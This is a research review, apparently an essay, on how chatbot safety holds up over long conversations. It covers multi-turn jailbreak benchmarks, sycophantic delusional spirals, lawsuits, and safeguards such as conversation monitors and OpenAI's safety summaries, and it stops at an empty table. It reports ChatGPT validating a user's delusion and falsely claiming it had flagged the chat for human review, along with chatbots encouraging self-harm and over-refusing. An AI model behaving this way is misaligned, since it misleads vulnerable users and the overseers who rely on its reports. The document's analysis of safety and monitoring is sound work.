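Suppose that every reply has the same chance p of being unsafe, and that the replies are independent, meaning that an unsafe reply makes no other reply more or less likely to be unsafe. Each reply is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n replies are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe, about 36% of 50-reply conversations (0.98^50) will contain only safe replies. The other 64% will contain at least one unsafe reply, even though the fiftieth reply is no more likely to be unsafe than the first.

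Under these assumptions, earlier refused requests have no effect on the last one, which succeeds by chance. The model can still look as if the user wore it down, because a user who wants one particular answer stops once he has it, so the unsafe reply comes at the end of the transcript. Anyone who reads thirty refusals followed by an unsafe reply will naturally think the earlier requests helped produce it.

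The formula explains why the attack success rate, counted by conversation, rises with length, but not why the safe-response rate would fall. Under the formula that rate should stay at 98% throughout, whereas Salmani and Lewis found that it dropped steeply. So either how the model responded or what the user sent changed during their conversations.

It could be only that one unsafe reply leads to others. If the chance of a first unsafe reply stays at 2% but every reply after it is unsafe too, the safe-response rate at the fiftieth reply is 36%. To find out whether resistance weakens, a researcher has to look only at the conversations that have not failed yet and ask how many fail next. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use the general formula: if h(u) is the hazard in round u, the chance of getting through t rounds without a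 failure is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

When every h equals p, this is just (1 − p)^t.

The hazard changes over time in different ways for different models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task similar to the marshmallow test for children, in which a model must repeatedly choose to wait instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini had a low hazard that stayed nearly constant, as the simple formula assumes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three simulated minutes. Llama-3.1-8B failed either early or late, and its hazard rose again after minute 14. Giving in to a craving is very different from giving harmful help, but these results are a reason not to assume that p is constant for every model.

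Independence is also doubtful, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. In the extreme case where 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average failure rate is still 2%, but fifty attempts at the same request succeed only 2% of the time, not 64%. *TAF-MED* shows a milder version of this clustering. If its unsafe replies had been independent, about 87% of its three-reply medical conversations would have contained at least one. Only 71.6% did, because the failures tended to fall in the same conversations. Plugging an average failure rate into the formula is therefore likely to overstate what persistence achieves.

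### The same effort in fresh conversations

The most direct way to settle the argument is to give a tester fifty messages in a single conversation and another fifty that each open a new one. In the separate conversations, the tester can still use what earlier refusals revealed to word the next attempt. If both approaches succeed equally often, the accumulated conversation did not help the tester.

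*Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025) makes roughly this comparison, using automated attacks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety training.) Multi-turn attacks did about as well as single-message attacks sampled repeatedly, once the comparison allowed for what an attacker learns from refusals. This is the sceptics' best evidence, but it is limited to automated attackers and models from 2025, and similar success rates don't prove the two kinds of attack succeed for the same reason.

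In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker's effort alone matters. They ran five published multi-turn attack methods against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using the same 159 harmful requests. In the generous setting, each method could use up to 50 interactions with the model. In the restricted setting, it could use at most 10, with no more than three retries at any step and no restarts.

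Three of the five methods lost between 12 and 36 percentage points in the restricted setting. Against GPT-5, one fell from 81% to 46%. A good part of these three methods' reported success therefore came from being allowed to search for longer. The other two lost less than 8 points on any model, and one of them did slightly better on three of the four models, so a large number of attempts can't fully explain the methods' success.

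Zhang and colleagues also found that repeating one fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually succeeded about as often as working through a list of different strategies. When they gave each method the same budget and counted a success only if three judges agreed, the two best methods were the ones that wrote each message in response to the model's previous replies. They suggest that this responsiveness may be why. That fits the sceptics' claim that users adapt, but a method that responds to the conversation also builds up a history, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of the history.

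For some methods, the choice of judge changed the results even more than the budget did. Success rates fell by 5 to 69 points when all three judges had to agree, and one method dropped from 87% to 18% on GPT-4o. A judge's mistakes accumulate the same way a model's do. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will report a successful attack in 64% of fifty-reply conversations where every reply is safe.

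*MT-JailBench* shows that a tester's effort has a large effect on the attack success rate, but it doesn't settle whether conversation length matters. Its main experiments have no single-message attacks for comparison, and the restricted setting both shortened the conversations and reduced the number of tries. The results therefore don't show how well the same effort would have worked in fresh conversations.

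### Length without pressure

Researchers can also test the effect of length without the user's added effort by putting the same harmful request to a model twice, once on its own and once at the end of a long, harmless conversation. Because the request is identical, better wording can't explain any difference in the model's responses.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!". They then placed the finished dialogue before each of 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry, biology and medicine, and compared the responses with those the model gave without the dialogue. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. The increase was large for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, smaller for Grok 4.3 and marginal for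 GPT-4.1 nano. Two Claude models were already almost always safe and stayed that way.

If sixty messages were enough to weaken a model's safety training, these rates should have gone down. But the improvement may partly reflect what the models talked about. Left to themselves, several drifted into meditative and spiritual language that few users would produce, though a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash less likely to give harmful answers. Part of the improvement in Grok 4.3 may be over-refusal, since it refused about six times as many harmless requests after the dialogue. Gemini and DeepSeek showed no such increase. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also suggest that open-ended dialogue may work differently from a conversation in which someone is pressing for harmful answers.

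Much longer texts have less predictable effects. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents (language models that can use tools) and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random text as the padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper's figures for 200,000 tokens differ. The rate is about 10% in the summary and about half the original in the results. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout its tests.

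Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm, because the agents were also losing the ability to complete tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had nothing to do with safety training. At these lengths, a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety unless researchers also test what the model can still do.

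Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested factual accuracy by asking three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier prompts. When those prompts were neutral procedural remarks, all three models became more accurate as the conversation grew. Accuracy fell with length only in Qwen2.5, and only when the earlier prompts pushed it towards the wrong answer. Qwen2.5 also became less likely to answer that it didn't know. Factual accuracy may not behave like refusal, but here too the harm came from the content of the conversation.

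Yang and colleagues found that an earlier refusal makes the next one more likely. Replies in one conversation are therefore not independent, which counts against the strict version of the sceptics' view. But the finding is also a problem for their opponents, because a user whose requests keep being refused may be less likely to succeed in the tenth round of that conversation than in a new one.

Length by itself has no consistent effect on safety in these comparisons. OpenAI found that simulating further turns did not improve its forecasts of how models behave after release, which is compatible with this. Pressure and earlier concessions are more likely causes, and both tend to accumulate as a conversation gets longer.

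### A user who cannot adapt

The remaining possibility is that the user gets better at asking. Researchers can rule this out by writing every user message beforehand and sending them unchanged no matter how the model replies. In *TAF-MED*, for example, all eight models received the same opening message and the same two follow-up questions.

The share of unsafe replies still more than doubled at the first follow-up, so the safe-response rate can fall even when the user learns nothing from the model's replies. The hazard, which is the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far that fail at a given turn, is more informative. At the opening message, 26% of the conversations failed. Of the 2,915 that began with a fully safe reply, 54% failed at the first follow-up. Of the 1,350 still without an unsafe reply, only 17% failed at the second. The hazard rose and then fell, which fits neither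 the constant risk in the simple formula nor a steady erosion of safety.

Some of that late improvement may be an illusion, because the easiest conversations to break had already broken, leaving those in which the model was most resistant. This may also explain a result from Li and colleagues, who studied nine models that first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges to the answer. An abrupt change from one challenge to the next raised the risk that a model would abandon the right answer, but the risk was lower in conversations that had changed more in total. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. However, a conversation can only build up a large total change if the model keeps its answer for a while, so those conversations may have been the robust cases from the start.

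A fixed script still doesn't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the follow-up questions' wording. Sending each follow-up on its own, the usual control, wouldn't be a fair comparison here because the history can change whether a question is safe to answer. A question about which medicine doctors usually prescribe is harmless from a student but risky from someone who has just said that he won't see a doctor about a spreading infection. If a model answers both in the same way, the cause is a failure to apply information from two messages earlier rather than repeated attempts, and counting attempts doesn't measure that failure.

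### Why the cause matters if the risk is real

Even if long conversations produce more harmful replies mostly because they give users more attempts, users still receive those replies. Real users retry, reword their requests and open new chats, none of which takes skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that real jailbreak attempts are not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. It also finds that users kept trying at about the same rate while newer models gave fewer toxic replies. How often one person retries the same request is a separate question, and the answer would determine the value of n to use in the formula.

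A small failure rate can matter even if no user is persistent, because a product with many users receives many attempts even when every conversation is short. If a million people each send one harmful request to a model with a 2% failure rate, about 20,000 of them get what they asked for.

The cause matters mainly because a remedy for one problem can be useless against the other. Suppose a company limits conversations to 25 replies. If the accumulated history weakens the model, the limit should help, because each new conversation starts without that history. If attempts are independent, the limit does nothing against a determined user, since two conversations of 25 replies carry the same 64% risk as one of 50. It could even increase the risk where earlier refusals make a model firmer, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because a new conversation removes those refusals.

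If repeated attempts are the problem, a developer has to reduce the failure rate of each reply or the number of attempts. Reducing the failure rate enough is hard, because keeping the risk over fifty independent replies down to 1% requires a p of about 0.02%, a hundred times lower than in the example. Counting attempts is easier. Salmani and Lewis recommend safeguards that detect when someone keeps pursuing the same harmful goal and add up the risk over a conversation, which would help under either explanation. But the count has to carry over between conversations, or the safeguard will miss a user who opens a new chat.

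Adaptation creates a different problem, because a refusal that explains exactly what was wrong with a request is as useful to someone looking for a wording that works as it is to a nurse who worded a legitimate question badly. A developer worried about the first person can make refusals vaguer, but the nurse then gets less help rewording her question. If adaptation contributes little, there is no reason to withhold the explanation from her.

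The cause of the failures also determines whether a monitor can predict them. Li and colleagues built a simple monitor that estimates the risk at each turn, and it flagged most of the failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. This worked because the risk in those conversations varied with things the monitor could measure, such as a sudden change in the user's prompts. If every reply had carried the same independent 2% risk, the monitor would have had no change in risk to detect, and the only defence would have been to check each reply before the user saw it.

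## The case that the main harm builds up in ordinary use

Both sides of the argument about long conversations assume a user who wants something the model shouldn't provide. Other researchers, along with some clinicians and former laboratory staff, think the most serious failures happen to people who want an opinion, comfort or company, which the chatbot supplies. These users make no forbidden requests for the model to refuse, so tests that count successful attacks miss these failures.

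Clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) blame chatbots' validation of users. A person losing touch with reality needs reality testing, the psychiatric term for checking a belief against the evidence, often with the help of someone who doubts it. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is bad at this. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Columbia Magazine that people shouldn't rely on chatbots for emotional support at all. According to the magazine, about a third of US adults already ask them for personal guidance.

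Whether slow harm is the main harm depends partly on values. One person who gets real help with a weapon could hurt more people than would be hurt if a thousand users each had a bad month with a chatbot, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two kinds of harm. Evidence can settle only whether ordinary conversations cause serious harm, and how often.

### How a delusion takes shape

According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), researchers who looked at reported cases found that some people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, came to trust it, and only then raised personal or philosophical questions.

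Researchers described a pattern to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, in which a user offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the model affirms it, encourages it or helps to build on it. The user takes the reply as a sign that the idea has merit and comes back with a larger one. A friend or a therapist would push back at some point, but the model keeps supplying attention and reassurance. In the journal *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop between chatbots' tendencies and users' own biases, in which the belief hardens while the user grows closer to the chatbot and more isolated. Isolation removes the people most likely to object. Their simulations show that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs in this way, but not how often this happens.

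*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and on a sample of 560 it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

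More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to last more than twice as long. Such talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may both talk this way and chat for longer.

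Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, which seems typical of ordinary use, but they contained at most about 9% of the messages. The average log held more than 20,000 messages across about 250 conversations. A test that stops after ten turns, or even after Salmani and Lewis's hundred messages, covers very little of what these people experienced.

The logs show how a spiral unfolds but not how common spirals are, because many participants came from a support group and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may have received just as much flattery.

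### Allan Brooks's million words

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, including as a safety researcher. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, written after he left, Adler (2025) analysed the ChatGPT transcripts of Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, with Brooks's permission. The transcripts are more than a million words long.

Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount in their summaries of published cases that he first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. These questions were attempts at reality testing, but he was putting them to the system that had encouraged the idea, and it assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real.

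The belief spread beyond mathematics. By Adler's account, ChatGPT built up the ideas that the fate of the world depended on Brooks, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the episode at 300 hours over about three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day. Brooks got out of it with the help of Google's Gemini. Gemini hadn't been part of the conversation, so this fits the idea that the accumulated text kept ChatGPT repeating its earlier claims. But Gemini is also a different model, and its responses might have been more sceptical from the start.

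Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI. A few hours later, it said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no way to request human review or to see whether an automatic system had flagged a conversation. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the product had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it hadn't.

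When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm, and got a general message about chatbots' mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no better response. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

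A transcript can't show what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT. But he had no earlier illness and recovered after a second opinion, which makes it less likely that he would have become delusional anyway. The flattery and the invented reports were faults in the model's replies, but a better-trained model would not have changed the unused signal or the support team's form letters.

### Replies to someone in crisis

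OpenAI gave ChatGPT's response to suicidal intent as an example of safeguards that weaken in long conversations. The model's first replies might be cautious because the disclosure is new. As the person keeps talking, the model might respond warmly, as it should. After fifty messages, despair could be the ordinary subject, and the latest message would no longer stand out as a disclosure. The model may then start to agree with the person's reasons when it should question them.

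Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Users also expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these, 17% in one place and 33.3% in another.

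These rates pool early and late messages, so they are evidence that the replies were inconsistent, not that they got worse over time. In at least one case the replies improved. Alex Taylor, a man with serious mental illness, told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned violence, and police shot him dead later that day. According to the Rolling Stone reporting that Nolan summarizes, ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but the safety filters then took effect and later replies urged him to seek help. The main evidence that replies to suicidal users get worse as conversations get longer is therefore still OpenAI's own statement.

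### Reliance, and a four-week trial

Emotional reliance can develop without a single bad reply. A lonely man talks to a chatbot, feels better, and talks to it again the next evening. Because it is always available, he rings his friends less, which gives him more reason to open the chatbot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The groups combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal and the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

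The randomized results give little reason to think that a warm manner does harm in small doses. At equal amounts of use, people who used the expressive voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. But the version of the chatbot also affected how long people used it, so comparing people at equal use loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

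Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little across all the groups over the four weeks. Every group had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

People who spent more time each day with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it, so the pattern could also arise because people having a bad month turn to the chatbot for longer. Researchers would have to randomize the amount of use to separate these explanations.

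The trial also included nobody like Brooks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. If chatbots seriously harm one user in a thousand, a trial of 981 people would include about one such case on average, too few to detect.

### One and a half million conversations

Anthropic has studied far more conversations but knows much less about the people in them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to rate how likely each conversation was to "disempower" the user, meaning to lead them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

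About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user's view had been distorted, for example when a user acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most of these users still held the belief at the end. The second figure also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the first doesn't give the share of severe cases in which distortion occurred. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

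In most of the conversations that risked distorting the user's view of reality, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Typically the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer, much as in the Stanford researchers' account. But when users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude, the risk mostly stayed level. Escalation therefore seems to depend on what the user and the model are doing together, not just on how long they talk.

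In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for developers because preference training rewards replies that people like at the time. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. A user who wants agreement may get it because training rewarded agreement, without having to push the model away from what its training rewards, as an attacker must.

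Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started to send feedback, or users may have come to trust chatbots more. The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so one person's slow decline over months would look like a series of unrelated chats.

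### How many people, and what caused it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Santa Clara University, so the figure for suicidal planning or intent comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so they can't be added together.

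Small errors matter a great deal at such low rates. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of people who are at risk and 99% of those who are not. Among a million users, it would flag 1,485 of the 1,500 at risk and 9,985 of the others, so only about 13% of those flagged would be real cases. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially. Detectors can also miss real cases, since people often talk about suicide in euphemisms.

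A weekly figure also does not measure how many people are affected over a longer period. The total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people show these signs every week, to more than 60 million, if they are different people each week.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any product with hundreds of millions of users has many who are suicidal or psychotic for unrelated reasons. Researchers would have to compare the rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots, and OpenAI's figures cover only users. Even a higher rate among users wouldn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because people in distress may seek chatbots out, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both distress and more time online.

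The figures are better evidence of how many people need a good reply in a given week. A bad answer is dangerous for someone who is already suicidal when the conversation begins, whatever caused their distress.

Outsiders can't check the estimates against the underlying conversations. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. His warning is more of a reason to doubt the improvements OpenAI announced in the same post than the prevalence figures, which reflect poorly on the company.

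### The lawsuits

Courts are now considering whether chatbots caused particular deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed against the company over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. Many of the private suits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California.

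Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, settled in January 2026 with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, as Straight Arrow reports. Neither the allegations against OpenAI nor the Character.AI settlement establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

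Many of the claims concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, a report on one of the newer suits. Most of Moore and colleagues' logs and all of the four-week trial involved the same model, so the evidence may overstate the risk from current models. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content from GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

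### What caution can cost

*AI psychosis* is a popular name for these spirals. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* notes that very few people are known to have suffered from it, while millions of conversations with chatbots are helpful. It also quotes the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who thinks people with no previous problems can be affected, but typically when they chat for hours on end and go without company, sleep or even food. Lack of sleep can itself bring on psychotic symptoms, so in such cases the hours spent chatting may do as much damage as anything the chatbot writes.

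Chatbots can also help people who are unwell. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots reduce loneliness and may help prevent suicide. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This result doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, or that a general-purpose product would do as well.

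If a model changes the subject or repeats a crisis number whenever someone sounds sad, it may drive away a person who has nobody else to talk to. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, so refusing to discuss them isn't automatically the safe choice. Clinicians often disagree about the best reply. Restrictions can also push people to other products. Straight Arrow reports that users left Character.AI after it made its bots safer and less compelling, and that a side industry of chatbots with weaker safeguards has appeared. If the people who leave are the most attached, stricter rules on a large platform could send those at greatest risk to the products with the fewest safeguards.

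These objections apply mostly to refusing to talk, and much less to disagreeing. Brooks wanted to know whether his discovery was real, and a model could have told him that it wasn't and kept talking to him. It is harder to know what to do when the only evidence is a few ambiguous messages, because the user may be writing a story or speaking in metaphor. Even with finished transcripts, Moore and colleagues had to revise their labelling tool many times before it could reasonably distinguish role-play from sincere statements. A chatbot has to make the same distinction during the conversation.

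## The case for safeguards around the model

Even a well-trained chatbot will sometimes misjudge an ambiguous message. Some researchers and companies therefore design the rest of the deployed system to limit the harm when the model fails.

The companies' own figures support that expectation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, but even a 1% failure rate produces many failures over a large number of replies.

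A second layer can greatly reduce the risk. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests and a separate check misses 10% of those, only 0.2% get through. The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that the check works as well on requests the model gets wrong as on the others.

### What each safeguard can see

A single-message classifier estimates how risky each message is on its own. It can catch an openly harmful request, but it would not catch the pupil who got his answer from the homework tutor in nine messages, because each message looked like an ordinary question.

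A conversation-level monitor rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives, so it can detect that the hints add up to the answer. How well this works depends largely on how it combines what it reads. If nineteen messages each get a risk score of 0.1 and one gets 0.9, the average is 0.14, only slightly higher than if the dangerous message weren't there. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis concluding that this kind of averaging can't be sufficient.

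The monitor also needs a good classifier. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested Llama Guard on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, having it reread the growing conversation at every turn. Its statistical power, roughly the share of unsafe cases it catches, stayed below 0.8. On a different set, made up of single exchanges, a classifier trained for that set came close to 1. A company can run such a monitor only if it keeps the whole session, as *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) points out about tools that generate illustrated stories over several requests.

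A safeguard can also check the model's finished reply before the user receives it. The same question can lead to a general explanation or a usable set of instructions, and only a check on the reply can show which one the model gave. This check causes a delay, because a product that normally displays replies word by word has to hold them back until the check is finished. *Cognitive Firewall* uses three checks before the model runs and a fourth on its reply.

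Routing sends a flagged conversation to another model, perhaps a slower one with more training on crises. The user still gets an answer, which is an advantage over a refusal. But the second model normally receives the same conversation history, including any concessions the first model made. If earlier concessions make later ones more likely, the second model has the same problem unless the software also removes or summarizes that history.

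Crisis banners appear alongside the conversation without changing it. On Claude.ai, a small model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags one, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for the user's country, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Including fiction reduces the need to tell role-play from sincere statements, since an unnecessary banner does little harm to a novelist. The banner can appear even when the main model's reply is poor.

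OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature goes further by involving another person. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and the contact receives a short alert with no transcript.

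ChatGPT also suggests breaks to some people after long use. A break reminder depends only on how long someone has been chatting, so it can work even when nothing in the text looks dangerous. Allan Brooks, who was using ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day, would have had many chances to see one. Someone who spends half an hour with a chatbot every evening for months is less likely to see one, and anyone can ignore it.

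The most drastic step is ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these models could end a chat in Anthropic's consumer products if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it was unsure whether its models have welfare that matters morally, though it also expected safety benefits. Claude may end a chat only when several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

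The user can't add messages to a closed chat but can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Closing a chat therefore stops its accumulated history from growing but does little to limit the number of attempts. Editing an earlier message could help a persistent user, because it removes the refusals that followed it.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Most of these safeguards don't track users from one chat to the next. For example, a man might write on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask how to find out where someone works, a question that seems unremarkable without Monday's message.

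OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier context that bears on safety, such as signs of distress or possible harmful intent. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in a later conversation only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context with care, for example by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer.

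The summaries are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalize its replies. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" and doesn't say how long that is. A few days would be long enough to detect the risk in the example of the man, but could be too short to detect a decline over several months.

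OpenAI internally tested GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on cases that spanned several conversations. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also reports gains within single long conversations. The company built the tests from difficult cases and does not separate the effect of the summaries from that of the additional training.

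The post also doesn't give the underlying rates. A 52% improvement could take a model from 10% safe responses to about 15%, or from 60% to 91%. But a rate can't exceed 100%, so the model failed at least a quarter of these difficult tests before the change. Its earlier rate of safe responses was at most about 66% for harm to others and 72% for suicide and self-harm, or 48% and 61% if OpenAI meant percentage points.

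OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying, because an incorrect summary could lead ChatGPT to respond to someone with unwarranted caution in an unrelated conversation. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the scale starts at 1, 4.34 could mean that most summaries had small faults, or that five in six were perfect and the rest entirely wrong. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference in ordinary chats between replies with and without the summaries.

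### A monitor that reads the drafted reply

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, tried to build a monitor that intervenes at the right moment. Someone with a harmful aim may begin with questions that any chemistry student would ask. Blocking those questions penalizes students, but if the monitor waits too long, the person already has what they need. Here a turn is a message and its reply, and the right moment to block is

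t* = the first turn t at which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

where x_t is the conversation up to and including the drafted reply, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if x_t contains enough information for a capable person to carry out g. In a harmless conversation this never happens, so the monitor should never block.

Their monitor, TurnGate, is a language model with 4 billion parameters. To train and test it, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, which produced 8,000 successful conversations. They matched these with 8,000 harmless conversations that used similar technical vocabulary, and held back 15% of the goals and topics for the final test. TurnGate first learned from labelled turns, and a second stage then rewarded it for blocking exactly at t* and penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

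| Monitor | Text it received | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful ones missed | Blocked early | Blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
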